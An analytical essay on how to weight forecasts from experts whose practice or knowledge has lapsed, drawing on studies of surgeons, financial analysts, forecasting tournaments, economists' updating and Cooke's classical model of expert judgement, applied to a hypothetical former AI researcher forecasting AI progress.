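Weaker doctors may also be more likely to stop practising, which can completely hide a decline in skill. In a hypothetical group of 100 surgeons aged 40, half lose 2% of their patients and half lose 4%, for an average of 3%. Over the next twenty years, every surgeon's loss rate rises by half a percentage point, and 40 of the weaker 50 stop operating. The remaining 60 lose an average of (50 × 2.5% + 10 × 4.5%) ÷ 60 = 2.8% of their patients. Anyone comparing surgeons aged 40 with surgeons aged 60 would conclude that surgeons improve with age, even though every one of them got worse.

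In AI, too, companies promote some of their best researchers into management and lose others to start-ups, and some people leave because they weren't very good. A simple comparison of people who still build models with people who have stopped would therefore mix the effect of stopping with the reasons for it, and it isn't obvious which group would look better.

### Days away from the operating room

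Comparing surgeons with themselves avoids much of this difficulty. In *The Nature of Surgeon Human Capital Depreciation*, Hockenberry and Helmchen (2014) examined whether a surgeon's patients did worse when the surgeon had gone longer without operating. They used data on 56,315 coronary bypass operations performed by 188 surgeons in Pennsylvania between 2006 and 2010. Their model gives each surgeon a separate baseline, so lasting differences in talent between surgeons do not affect the comparison.

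More patients died when their surgeon had been away longer. Helmchen told New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) that about 2,700 of every 100,000 bypass patients die before leaving hospital, and that each extra day the surgeon has been away adds about 70 deaths.

Surgeons coming back from a break might start with easy patients, which would hide some of the effect, or with the most urgent ones, which would exaggerate it. Hockenberry and Helmchen therefore looked separately at emergency patients, whom surgeons have little chance to choose. They did the same for surgeons who did at least 100 bypasses a year.

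| Patients | Extra deaths in hospital per day away (percentage points) | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.07 | 2.5% |
| Emergency admissions | 0.20 | 5.0% |
| Patients of high-volume surgeons | 0.17 | 6.8% |
| Emergency admissions under high-volume surgeons | 0.40 | 11.4% |

Patient selection is a less likely explanation, because the effect was largest where choosing patients was hardest and the length of the gap did not predict how many other illnesses patients had. The larger effect among busy surgeons is surprising, since Tsugawa found no decline with age among high-volume doctors. Hockenberry and Helmchen suggest that low-volume surgeons may operate on healthier patients, who survive a small lapse. The two results may also be compatible, since regular practice could protect a doctor's skill over decades while a break could still harm a busy surgeon's performance.

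Time since a surgeon's last operation of any kind mattered more than time since the last bypass, which had no statistically significant effect in the full sample. Surgeons who spend the week operating on heart valves seem to stay in practice for bypasses. By analogy, Ruth would have lost less by moving from language models to image models than by giving up model-building.

Treatment costs fell by about 0.6% for each day a surgeon had been away. Hockenberry and Helmchen infer that returning surgeons overlook complications, which lowers costs because those complications go untreated. If the surgeons had become clumsier instead, costs should have risen, since slower work and extra procedures are expensive.

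Applying the daily figure to Ruth's three years would be a mistake. At 0.067 percentage points a day, 1,095 days would add 73 points to mortality, and three-quarters of the patients would die. The average gap in the study was only two days, and forgetting usually slows down after a fast start. In an earlier study of bypass surgery in Taiwan, which Hockenberry and Helmchen summarise, mortality rose much less than in proportion to the time away. It was 11–14% higher after breaks of 3 to 14 days than after shorter ones, and 22% higher after breaks of more than 15 days.

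More importantly, bypass surgery does not change in two days, so a surgeon back from a long weekend has lost only some sharpness. But Ruth's main problem is that AI has changed while she was away. The Pennsylvania study therefore measures the effect of lapsed practice but not of outdated information.

### From treating patients to forecasting

Ruth doesn't need steady hands to make a forecast, she can take a week to answer, and nobody will die if she misses something on the first day. In these respects, the surgical studies probably overstate how much lapsed practice would harm a forecast.

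In other respects, the comparison with medicine understates the problem of outdated knowledge in AI forecasting. The human body is much the same as it was when a 60-year-old doctor trained, and in Tsugawa's data older hospitalists' patients had no higher mortality from pneumonia, though they did from sepsis and heart failure. Doctors often find out within days whether a patient has recovered. When treatments change, professional bodies publish guidelines, so a doctor who has fallen behind can look up the current answer, but there is no such guideline for what AI will be able to do in 2028.

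The studies of doctors' knowledge are probably the closest medical parallel to Ruth's case, because a forecast depends directly on what the forecaster believes about the field. In a hospital, colleagues and checklists can catch some of the mistakes caused by old knowledge, which may be one reason knowledge falls more consistently with a doctor's age than patients' survival does. A forecast made alone has no such checks. Neither a test score nor a death rate can be converted into an error in years, so none of these studies can replace the invented 1.67. Better evidence would come from studies of forecasters, including tests of whether years of experience predict accuracy in an elicitation and comparisons of senior with junior AI researchers.

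Financial analysts forecast for a living and soon learn the outcomes. *Before an Analyst Becomes an Analyst* (Bradley, Gokkaya and Liu, 2017) examined analysts who forecast company earnings for brokerage firms, some of whom had worked in the industries they covered. One had spent seven years as a director of strategic planning at the broadcaster CBS. That experience was relevant to some of the companies the analyst covered, such as Comcast and Walt Disney, but not to the car-rental companies Hertz and Avis.

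Across 112,973 forecasts from 1983 to 2011, analysts with related industry experience were 3.6% more accurate than the others. On companies outside their old industry, they did no better than analysts with no industry experience, so the advantage did not come from general ability. For comparison, an analyst with nine years of forecasting experience was 2.1% more accurate than one with three, though some of that difference may be because poor forecasters leave the profession.

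Bradley and colleagues think that analysts who used to work in an industry benefit more from understanding it than from friends who pass them information. They cannot completely rule out the influence of contacts, but the advantage of industry experience did not shrink after US regulators prohibited companies from disclosing information selectively to analysts.

The 3.6% does not show how quickly the advantage fades. *Thinking of becoming an equity analyst?* (LSE Business Review, 2017), by the same researchers, describes a comparison of analysts with related experience, unrelated experience and none. Someone who left retail last year and someone who left it fifteen years ago both count as having related experience when they cover a retailer. The 3.6% is an average over both, so if the advantage disappears after ten years, it must be larger than 3.6% for people who left recently.

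All these analysts had left their old jobs, so the benefit of hands-on experience lasted at least for a while after they left. They also kept following the industry as part of their work. Ruth's forecasts might likewise keep much of the benefit of her years at the company if she stays in contact with model-builders, but an expert who has lost touch with the field can't count on keeping that benefit.

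The advantage also shifts the best weights only a little. If the analyst with industry experience has a typical error 3.6% smaller than a colleague's, and their errors are independent, the best weights are 52% for the experienced analyst and 48% for the colleague. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the best weights are 59% and 41%. An office that had to estimate these weights from a short record would do about as well with a plain average.

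Experience from other jobs seems to carry over too. *Sell-Side Analysts with Accounting Experience* (Andres, Brochet and colleagues, 2025) found that analysts who had worked in accounting forecast earnings more accurately, particularly if they had substantial experience in public accounting. *Career Experience and Executive Performance* (Huang, Hugon and colleagues) studied company executives who had previously worked as analysts, with an average of six years in research. The earnings forecasts they issued as executives were 27.2% more accurate than those of other executives. The benefits of forecasting practice may therefore last after a person changes jobs, though companies may also have hired analysts who were unusually good to begin with.

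## Old and new forecasts in tournaments and economic panels

Forecasting tournaments record when each person made a forecast and, once the question resolves, how accurate it was. Organisers can use these records to test rules for discounting old forecasts. Nobody can yet test such rules on forecasts about 2047. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the best-known tournaments. Most of their questions were about geopolitics, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership within four months.

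### Decay and extremizing in the Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project, a team under the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won IARPA's 2011–2015 tournament. More than 2,000 people forecast dozens of events in a year and could change their answers whenever they liked. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, tried three adjustments to the plain average of the answers:

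- more weight for people who did well on tests of reasoning, numeracy and political knowledge;
- less weight for older forecasts, using exponential decay;
- extremizing, which means pushing the average away from 50%.

Extremizing helped most and the test scores least. A decay time constant of a couple of days usually worked best. With a constant of two days, a forecast keeps 37% of its weight after two days and 3% after a week. On some days, too few people made forecasts to rely on that day's forecasts alone.

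At that rate, Ruth's workshop answer from early 2024 would have lost almost all its weight within two weeks. But the rate suits questions that resolve within months, where each day's news can matter and outcomes get easier to predict as the deadline approaches. An election forecast made two weeks ago may not account for the final polls, but two weeks of news would add very little to a forecast about 2047. An office that used the same decay rate for such long-range forecasts would discard good ones.

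Extremizing has a less obvious connection with stale expertise. Averages tend to lie too close to 50% because each person knows only part of what the group knows, and people who know little sensibly answer near 50%. The usual correction, for an average p, is:

corrected forecast = pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Ungar and colleagues used values of a between 3 and 4. With a = 3, an average of 70% becomes 93%. In the earlier example, the plain average of 40% for Ruth and the active researcher becomes 23%, while the weighted average stays at 50%. The choice of weights now changes the result by 27 percentage points instead of ten.

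The exponent came from a large crowd, so it is too strong for two people's answers. It is also too strong for a large panel whose members share an outdated view. If they average 20%, extremizing lowers the forecast to 1.5%, which raises the Brier score from 0.64 to 0.97 if the event happens. Ungar and colleagues accept that there may be no case for extremizing when everyone gives the same answer.

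The project later compared its combined forecasts with prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes. Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls and scored them on 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than the polls' plain average. But polls of people working in teams beat the markets once the researchers discounted older forecasts, weighted people by past performance and recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest early in long questions. The project also gave extra weight to people who updated often. Because the researchers applied these adjustments together, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from discounting old forecasts.

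Any such scheme needs an assumption about what it means when a forecaster does not update. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues analysed the project's data by assuming that anyone who did not update on a given day still held the same belief. This is reasonable for someone who read the news and saw no reason to change their forecast, but it treats the forecast of someone who had forgotten the question as more current than it was.

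### The Metaculus rules

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, discounts forecasts by their order instead of their age in days. It calculates its Community Prediction as follows:

1. Keep only each person's latest forecast.
2. Number the forecasts from the oldest, 1, to the newest.
3. Give forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n.
4. Take the weighted median, the value with half of the total weight on either side.

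On a question with 100 forecasters, the newest forecast has 1.7 times the weight of the one ten places behind it and 19 times the weight of the one fifty places behind. The newest twelve have about half the total weight, so if opinion changes sharply, roughly ten new forecasts are enough to move the Community Prediction a long way.

A Metaculus employee points out in *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* that this rule does not account for how old a forecast is. A forecast on a busy question can lose most of its weight in an afternoon, while a two-year-old forecast still has the highest weight if it is the newest on its question.

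Metaculus now limits this problem by withdrawing a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime, unless the forecaster renews it or has changed the setting. That period is six days for a 60-day question and three years for a question open from 2020 to 2050. If Ruth had entered her early 2024 answer on the longer question, it would still count in December 2026.

Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* describes a button that enters a person's old number again as a new forecast with one click. The new forecast gives real information if the person has checked the evidence and still agrees with their old answer, but not if they are merely responding to the reminder email. Both kinds of forecast get the same date and the same weight.

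The site also discounts old achievements when it ranks members. A gold medal for accuracy is worth ten points and a bronze is worth one, but the points halve every year, so a three-year-old gold is worth little more than a new bronze. This discount affects only the ranks on members' profiles, not the Community Prediction.

### A fresh crowd or a large one

Every rule of this kind gives up some of the crowd to get newer information. Himmelstein, Budescu and Han (2023), in *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds*, studied that trade-off in two very different datasets. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, IARPA's follow-up tournament, volunteers forecast geopolitical events weeks or months ahead. The European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters covers only a few economic indicators, but its forecasts extend up to several years ahead.

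A simple model shows why no single cut-off suits both. Suppose that one new forecast arrives each day, and that each forecaster misses that day's value of an index by about 10 points, independently of the others. The index moves at random, by about 2 points a day in a fast-moving field and 0.2 in a slow one. The table gives the typical error from averaging only the newest forecasts.

| Forecasts averaged | Typical error, fast-moving field | Typical error, slow-moving field |
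|---|---|---|
| Newest 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Newest 5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Newest 10 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Newest 20 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Newest 50 | 8.2 | 1.6 |
| All 100 | 11.5 | 1.5 |

In the fast-moving field, averaging about ten of the most recent forecasts works best, and averaging all hundred is worse than using a single forecast made that morning. In the slow-moving field, it is best to average all hundred. Real forecasters share many of their errors, which reduces the benefit of a large crowd and favours a somewhat smaller and fresher one. Diebold and colleagues found that adding economists to the US survey helped more for inflation than for growth, so dropping old forecasts may do more harm on one question than on another, even when the same panel answers both.

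Himmelstein and colleagues suggest that an organiser either discount old forecasts exponentially or keep only the most recent 20%. They also envisage a hybrid of the two. Their recommendations also cover choosing forecasters, because timing distorts individual scores. If Ruth says 40% in January, a colleague says 90% in November and the event happens in December, their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.01. The colleague may have scored better only because of ten more months of news. Himmelstein and colleagues show how to replace raw scores with statistical models, which can treat an early forecast like a hard exam question and give more credit for getting it right.

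The trade-off hardly arises within a single round of an economic survey, because everyone answers at about the same time. It does arise if the organiser fills gaps in the latest round with answers from earlier ones.

### Discounting from the moment opinion changed

News tends to come in bursts, which smooth decay cannot represent. Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024), in *Kairosis*, describe a method for detecting these bursts from the forecasts. It starts by assuming a one-in-ten chance that something important happens between each forecast and the next. On its own, this assumption makes a forecast's weight decay exponentially with the number of forecasts made since, instead of the number of days.

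The method then treats every past moment as a possible change point. It sorts the forecasts into five bins (0–20%, 20–40% and so on) and checks whether those made before the moment and those made after it look like two separate clusters. This gives, for each moment, the probability that the most recent change happened then. Each forecast is weighted by the probability that it was made after that change, and the final answer is again a weighted median.

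Hassoun and colleagues' worked example has three candidate moments for a change, with probabilities of 0.5%, 95.9% and 3.7%. Forecasts made just before the middle moment get a weight of 0.005, and those made just after it get 0.963. Results from real data are less extreme. On a Metaculus question about whether Donald Trump would be president in 2019, the method found a probable change in early August 2017. By October, forecasts made before that change had weights under 0.25, and later ones had weights of 0.8 to 1.

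Hassoun and colleagues tested the method on 650 Metaculus questions, which were open for 145 days and drew 893 forecasts on average. The skill score below compares each method with an unweighted median. A perfect forecaster would score 1, and a negative score means that the method did worse than the unweighted median.

| Weighting | Mean Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Every forecast equal | 0.143 | 0 |
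| Kairosis | 0.137 | 0.060 |
| Most recent 20% only | 0.143 | −0.135 |
| Exponential decay | 0.151 | −0.211 |

Exponential decay surprisingly did worse than no decay, although the Good Judgment Project gained from it. The decay was probably too fast. When each forecast has nine-tenths of the weight of the next, the latest seven hold about half of the total weight, even on questions with hundreds of forecasts. Hassoun and colleagues report that this rate was close to the best for smooth decay too. That is hard to reconcile with their table, because very slow decay is nearly the same as equal weights, which scored 0.143. Kairosis probably beats well-tuned smooth decay, but by a smaller margin than in these results.

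Kairosis should have its largest advantage when opinion jumps. A smooth curve that reduces the weight of older forecasts slowly keeps too many from before the jump, and one that reduces it quickly loses good forecasts in quiet periods. Kairosis has no protection against a crowd that jumps the wrong way, and Hassoun and colleagues show four questions on which it followed the crowd to the wrong answer. The gain was also smaller and less certain on more than 200 questions where people forecast a quantity, which is closer to asking for the date of an AI milestone.

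A government office with a panel of ten would have too few forecasts to find a change point with these calculations, but it could choose one itself. If it thinks reasoning models changed the outlook for AI, it could heavily discount forecasts made before they arrived and weight later ones roughly equally. That seems better than discounting every forecast by the same percentage per year, though the choice of event would depend on the office's own view of AI progress, which may also be out of date.

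### What predicts a forecaster's accuracy

If the date of a forecast is only part of what matters, the rest depends on the forecaster. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, describe a forecaster's past accuracy as the best predictor of future accuracy, ahead of subject knowledge and reasoning ability, though accurate forecasters need both.

A forecaster's track record takes time to build, however. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, examined what an organiser can use in the meantime, using data from two seasons of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Before forecasting, volunteers took tests of reasoning, thinking style and subject knowledge, and said how confident they were in their answers. These measures helped predict accuracy early on, when few questions had resolved. As results came in, past performance became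 the stronger predictor.

The first season had 188 questions, which stayed open for an average of 68 days. The 326 people in the main sample made about two forecasts on each question they tried, so a typical forecast could easily go weeks without an update or never get one.

*Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from the Good Judgment Project and found that the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes. Less skilled forecasters tended to confirm their first answer or make rare, large revisions, so a habit of reaffirming old forecasts is a slightly bad sign.

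These patterns do not prove that updating more often would make a person more accurate. People who updated often also looked up more information. Those who made small changes did better because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction. If the office told Ruth to revise her answer every week, she might just add noise to it.

Ungar and colleagues found that weighting forecasts by self-rated expertise brought only a marginal benefit. Forecasters had some idea of when they were ignorant but were poor at judging how their knowledge compared with everyone else's. So Ruth's own opinion of how current she is probably deserves little weight.

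The evidence is mixed on whether an organiser should go further and keep only the best people. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found that small, elite crowds were more accurate than larger, less select ones, in both polls and markets. But the Metaculus employee found that, on that site's yes-or-no questions, the five members with the highest reputation scores did worse together than everyone else combined, and even groups of up to thirty never clearly beat the full crowd.

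The Metaculus reputation score rewards participation as well as accuracy, which may explain some of the difference, but staleness may explain more. The Good Judgment Project gave its top 2% of forecasters the chance to work together each year, whereas the best Metaculus members answered when they felt like it. The employee imagines ten excellent forecasters who meet for one afternoon. They might be more accurate than a crowd of 200 that day but less accurate over two years, because some members of the crowd keep updating their forecasts as news arrives. An office that recruits a distinguished panel for a single workshop, as Ruth's office did in 2024, gets the panel's accuracy on that day but no later updates.

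### Economists who are slow to update

Professional economists' published forecasts lag behind the news, even though they follow their subject for a living. In *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko (2015) estimated the lag without needing to know what any forecaster had read.

Their reasoning starts from a theory called sticky information, in which a share λ (lambda) of economists keep their old view each quarter while the rest catch up with all the news. The average forecast then moves only part of the way to where it should be, and has to move further later. A panel that has just raised its inflation forecast will therefore tend to find that it should have raised it more. If everyone were up to date, the latest revision would not help an outsider predict the forecast's error.

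Coibion and Gorodnichenko tested this with a regression on the panel's average forecasts:

outcome − forecast = constant + β × (forecast − previous forecast of the same outcome) + unpredictable error

Under sticky information, β (beta) equals λ ÷ (1 − λ). The estimate of β for US inflation forecasts is about 1.2, which gives a λ of about 0.55, meaning that a little over half the economists keep using old information each quarter. The average time between updates is 1 ÷ (1 − λ), or about 2.2 quarters, which is six to seven months.

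Suppose news arrives that should raise the panel's inflation forecast from 2% to 3%. In the first quarter, the average forecast rises only to 2.45%. The remaining 0.55 points are about 1.2 times the 0.45-point revision, as the regression predicts. After a year, the average is still about 0.09 points below 3%.

The β of 1.2 comes from quarterly forecasts of US inflation, and there is no reason to expect AI forecasters to have the same one. If a panel had just moved its median date two years earlier, applying the same correction would move it another 2.4 years earlier. Metaculus's 50% date for AGI recently moved two years later, so an office that had extrapolated from earlier revisions might have corrected in the wrong direction.

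Noisy information could also explain β. Every economist may update every quarter but see only noisy evidence, and so sensibly move only part of the way toward it. If they all put 45% of the weight on the new evidence and 55% on their previous view, the regression again gives 1.2. If information is sticky, the office should find out who has updated recently and give their forecasts more weight. This would achieve nothing if information is noisy, because everyone's forecast is equally recent. The regression uses panel averages, so it cannot identify an economist whose forecast is out of date under either theory.

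### New forecasts from people out of practice

All the weighting rules above use the date or order of the forecast. When Ruth answers the office's question in December 2026, her answer becomes the newest. Even if she relied on what she remembers from 2023, Metaculus would give her answer the highest weight, the Good Judgment Project's decay would not reduce it, and kairosis would count the answer as coming after whatever changed opinion in the years since she left her company.

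The tournament evidence shows that forecasts deserve less weight as they age, at a rate that depends on how quickly the news changes. It does not show that a new forecast deserves less weight because its author has long been out of practice. The studies compare older forecasts with newer ones, and accurate forecasters with inaccurate ones, but not people who recently did the work in question with people who stopped years ago.

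Frequent updating comes closest, since someone who revises an answer every week is presumably following the subject. But a person can follow a subject without any hands-on experience of it. Most geopolitical news is also public, so a retired diplomat and a serving one can read the same reports on a forthcoming election, whereas a former model-builder can't read a company's unpublished training results. To measure the effect of lapsed practice, an organiser would have to ask entrants when they last built a model, give them all the same current information, and compare the accuracy of forecasts made on the same day.

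## Testing experts with questions whose answers are known

A tournament takes months to show who is accurate, so an organiser who needs weights sooner can give the experts a test. In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method called the classical model for turning test results into weights. In *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane describe it as the best known method of its kind. Analysts have used it to study nuclear safety, food poisoning and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

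Experts answer the questions the organiser cares about along with seed questions, whose true answers the organiser already knows or will soon learn. The organiser then weights each expert's other answers by how well that expert did on the seed questions. If Ruth's information about AI is three years old, her answers to a good set of seed questions should quickly reveal it.

### From answers to weights

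For each seed question, an expert gives three numbers: a low value with a 5% chance that the truth is below it, a median, and a high value with a 5% chance that the truth is above it. These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, then over many questions 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the highest.

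The calibration score compares those percentages with what happened. If there are N questions, and s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true answers in the four intervals, then:

D = s₁ ln(s₁ ÷ 0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂ ÷ 0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃ ÷ 0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄ ÷ 0.05)

calibration score = probability that χ² exceeds 2 × N × D

An empty interval adds nothing to D. The chi-squared distribution (χ²), here with three degrees of freedom, describes how far counts differ from their expected values by chance. The score is therefore roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

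Suppose the office asks ten questions about quantities that have been rising. For the active researcher, the true answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the four intervals. D is 2 × 0.1 × ln(2) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.45) = 0.044, so 2 × N × D is 0.89 and the calibration score is 0.83. For Ruth, whose answers lag behind the trend, the true answers fall 0, 1, 4 and 5. Half of them are above values that she gave the truth only a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding. Her D is 0.954, so 2 × N × D is 19.1 and her calibration score is about 0.0003.

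An expert could get a good calibration score by giving absurdly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. It compares the expert's intervals with a background range that covers everybody's answers. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of that range in the expert's four intervals, then:

information = 0.05 ln(0.05 ÷ r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45 ÷ r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45 ÷ r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05 ÷ r₄)

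On a typical question about a test marked from 0 to 100, the researcher might answer 60, 70 and 80, and Ruth 40, 50 and 60. Their information scores are almost the same. But if Ruth suspects that the field has advanced, she could keep her median of 50 and raise her high value to 80. Across the ten questions, that might bring four of the five highest answers inside her range.

| Expert | Answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product |
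|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active researcher | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.16 | 0.96 |
| Ruth, narrow ranges | 0, 1, 4, 5 | 0.0003 | 1.15 | 0.0003 |
| Ruth, raised high values | 0, 1, 8, 1 | 0.055 | 0.69 | 0.038 |

Each expert's weight is proportional to the product. When Ruth is weighted alongside the active researcher, she gets 0.03% of the total weight with narrow ranges and 4% with the raised high values. Her medians are equally out of date in both cases, so the model reduces her weight mostly because she doesn't know how out of date she is.

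Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The organiser can choose the cut-off, or let software find the one that gives the best combined forecast. The software's choice leaves a single expert with all the weight in about 30% of cases, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014). With her raised high values, Ruth's score would be just enough to pass a cut-off of 0.05.

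### Performance weights against equal weights

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies in which panels of 4 to 21 experts had answered 7 to 17 seed questions. Performance weighting, which weights experts by measured accuracy, gave a better combined forecast than equal weighting in all but one study. The measure was again calibration times information. This comparison favors performance weighting because the same questions were used to set the weights and score the result.

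For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke set the weights with about 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the forecast on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck about one time in a thousand. Their combined score was 1.4 times that of equal weights, down from 3.4 times when the same questions were used for both weighting and scoring. In one study, performance weights won when tested on the same questions but lost on the held-out ones, no matter how many questions were used to set the weights.

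*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Performance weights did better than equal weights on held-out questions in 42 of the studies, because they produced narrower ranges. Their calibration was slightly worse, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights, although a perfectly calibrated expert would average only 0.5.

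Many offices want only a single number. One seed question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The average of 48 experts' medians was 533, because a few very high answers pulled it up. Cooke and colleagues got much closer by averaging the experts' whole probability distributions and taking the median of the result.

Across 570 such predictions, the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times the error from pooling distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error from pooling them with performance weights. Pooling therefore reduced the error by 32% with equal weights and 39% with performance weights, not by 46% and 65% as Cooke and colleagues report. Most of the improvement comes from asking experts for ranges and pooling the distributions. Weighting the experts by their test performance reduces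 the remaining error by about another 12%, which may be an overestimate because the weights were scored on the same questions used to set them.

### Disputes over the evidence

Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether the model works on questions that were not used to set the weights. As Colson and Cooke recount, he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and scored the forecast for the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Using the same method, Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage with 28 studies but no significant advantage with 40. Some of the disagreement may come from software, since Lin and Cheng's figures differ considerably from those of Cooke's own program.

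Cooke replies that removing one question at a time biases the test. If one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%, they deserve equal weight after five heads and five tails, and their combined forecast is 50%. With one of the tails removed, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined chance of tails drops to 32%. That forecast is then scored against the missing tail. Removing any other toss also lowers the forecast chance of the result that was removed.

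The bias is large only when a single answer can change the weights a lot, which would be a reason to distrust the weights anyway. Cooke also split the questions in half in the 13 older studies that had at least 16 of them, and performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke invented the method and is an author of most of this validation work, but the data are public and anyone can repeat the calculations.

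A more practical difficulty is having enough seed questions. EFSA asks for at least ten in each subfield. With only five, an expert whose four probability intervals contain 0, 1, 2 and 2 of the true answers has a calibration score of 0.10 and passes a cut-off of 0.05. With ten questions and the same proportions, the score is 0.006 and the expert fails.

Even sixteen questions can be too few to give stable weights. In a study that asked 20 experts about ice sheets, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions from the original 16. Eight experts received some weight with at least one set, and seven of those eight received all the weight with some sets and none with others. They accept that their tests support the method in general and not any particular weights.

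Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts are mostly noise, such as tiredness or an unlucky choice of questions. They shuffled each panel's answers among its members a thousand times, creating imaginary experts with no consistent ability. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than that of 95% of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. So some experts are better than their colleagues, at least for the length of one questionnaire. Shuffling can't show whether they would still be better three years later, after leaving the field.

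All these tests use some seed questions to predict results on other seed questions. Organisers rarely learn the true answers to the questions they care about, which is why they need experts. For a forecast about 2047, the office would have to assume that skill on the seed questions also applies to that forecast.

### Reputation and years of experience

An office that does not test its experts will probably choose them by reputation. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested how well reputation predicts performance among 123 specialists in health, biosecurity and ecology at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. Participants rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer factual questions in their field. In some workshops, they knew little about each other beyond a one-minute introduction. After the ratings, participants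 answered five to ten questions, discussed them, and answered again.

The participants largely agreed about who the experts were. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them was between 0.68 and 0.94 in every workshop. Colleagues gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84.

The ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Before discussion, the correlations between rating and accuracy ranged from 0.39 in favour of the highly rated experts to 0.22 against them. After discussion, they ranged from 0.47 in favour to 0.12 against. Nine of the twelve correlations favoured the highly rated experts. None was statistically significant, but most workshops had only 13 to 25 people, and a moderate correlation can easily miss significance in a group that small. Weighted by workshop size, the average correlation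 was about 0.18 in both rounds, which would account for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy. Reputation may help predict accuracy, but far less than the participants expected.

Burgman and colleagues conclude that years of experience and number of publications don't reliably predict accuracy either. This is an inference, because their tables compare accuracy only with colleagues' ratings. The inference is reasonable for years of experience, which correlated closely with the ratings, but weaker for publications, which correlated clearly with them in only two workshops. Neither measure shows how recently a person did the work.

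Discussion improved average accuracy in all six workshops. In the one on frog biology, several of the most experienced participants improved so much that the correlation between participants' ratings and their accuracy rose from -0.19 to 0.47. This was a single workshop of 13 people, but it suggests that someone like Ruth might be more accurate after an hour with active researchers than a test taken beforehand would indicate.

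### Official guidance on recent experience

EFSA normally prefers experts with as much relevant experience as possible, but makes an exception when there has been a "structural change". An expert whose long experience comes mostly from before the change may be less useful than one with far fewer years of experience but more of them since the change. New technology, new regulations or an expert's move to another country can all be structural changes. EFSA also warns that long experience can lead to entrenched thinking and overconfidence.

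If the arrival of reasoning models counts as a structural change, all fifteen of Ruth's years in AI came before it, while a researcher who started two years ago has two years of experience since. Under this rule, the newcomer could well be the better choice, though the guidance does not quantify how much better.

EFSA hardly applies the rule in its own worked example. The criteria for food scientists and inspectors require at least five years of relevant experience, without specifying how recent it must be. The sample questionnaire asks for the number of years but not the dates. More usefully, it asks what judgements people regularly make at work and how soon they find out whether they were right. Ruth's answers would show that she now assesses grant applications and gets little feedback about what AI can do.

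People learn to make good judgements only when they get regular, quick and reliable feedback on the results. EFSA contrasts weather forecasters, who get such feedback, with life-insurance underwriters, who may wait years for a claim. The underwriters' risk estimates had much the same biases as those of students with no experience of insurance. A researcher who trains models every day gets excellent feedback on training runs but almost none on ten-year forecasts, so recent hands-on experience may do little to improve those forecasts.

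EFSA also lists job title, confidence, media presence and the reputation of the expert's employer as unreliable signs of expertise. Many invitations to speak about the future of AI are probably based almost entirely on these signs. The guidance was still in use a decade after publication. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes courses in it for EFSA's staff and outside experts.

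### Seed questions about AI

To find out how current Ruth is, the office could ask her for low, median and high values for quantities such as:

- the time horizon that METR most recently published for a particular model;
- the longest time horizon that METR had published a year earlier;
- the lowest price of a model that reaches a given score on a given test;
- the number of major models that the leading companies released in the past three months.

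Asking experts for both the current figure and last year's helps show whether their level or their growth rate is out of date. In the earlier example, ability doubles every six months and has reached 4 hours, so the correct answers are 4 hours now and 1 hour a year ago. Someone who is a year behind but has the right growth rate would answer 1 hour now and 15 minutes a year ago. Someone who knows the latest figure but thinks ability doubles once a year, which is the harder mistake to correct, would answer 4 hours now and 2 hours a year ago.

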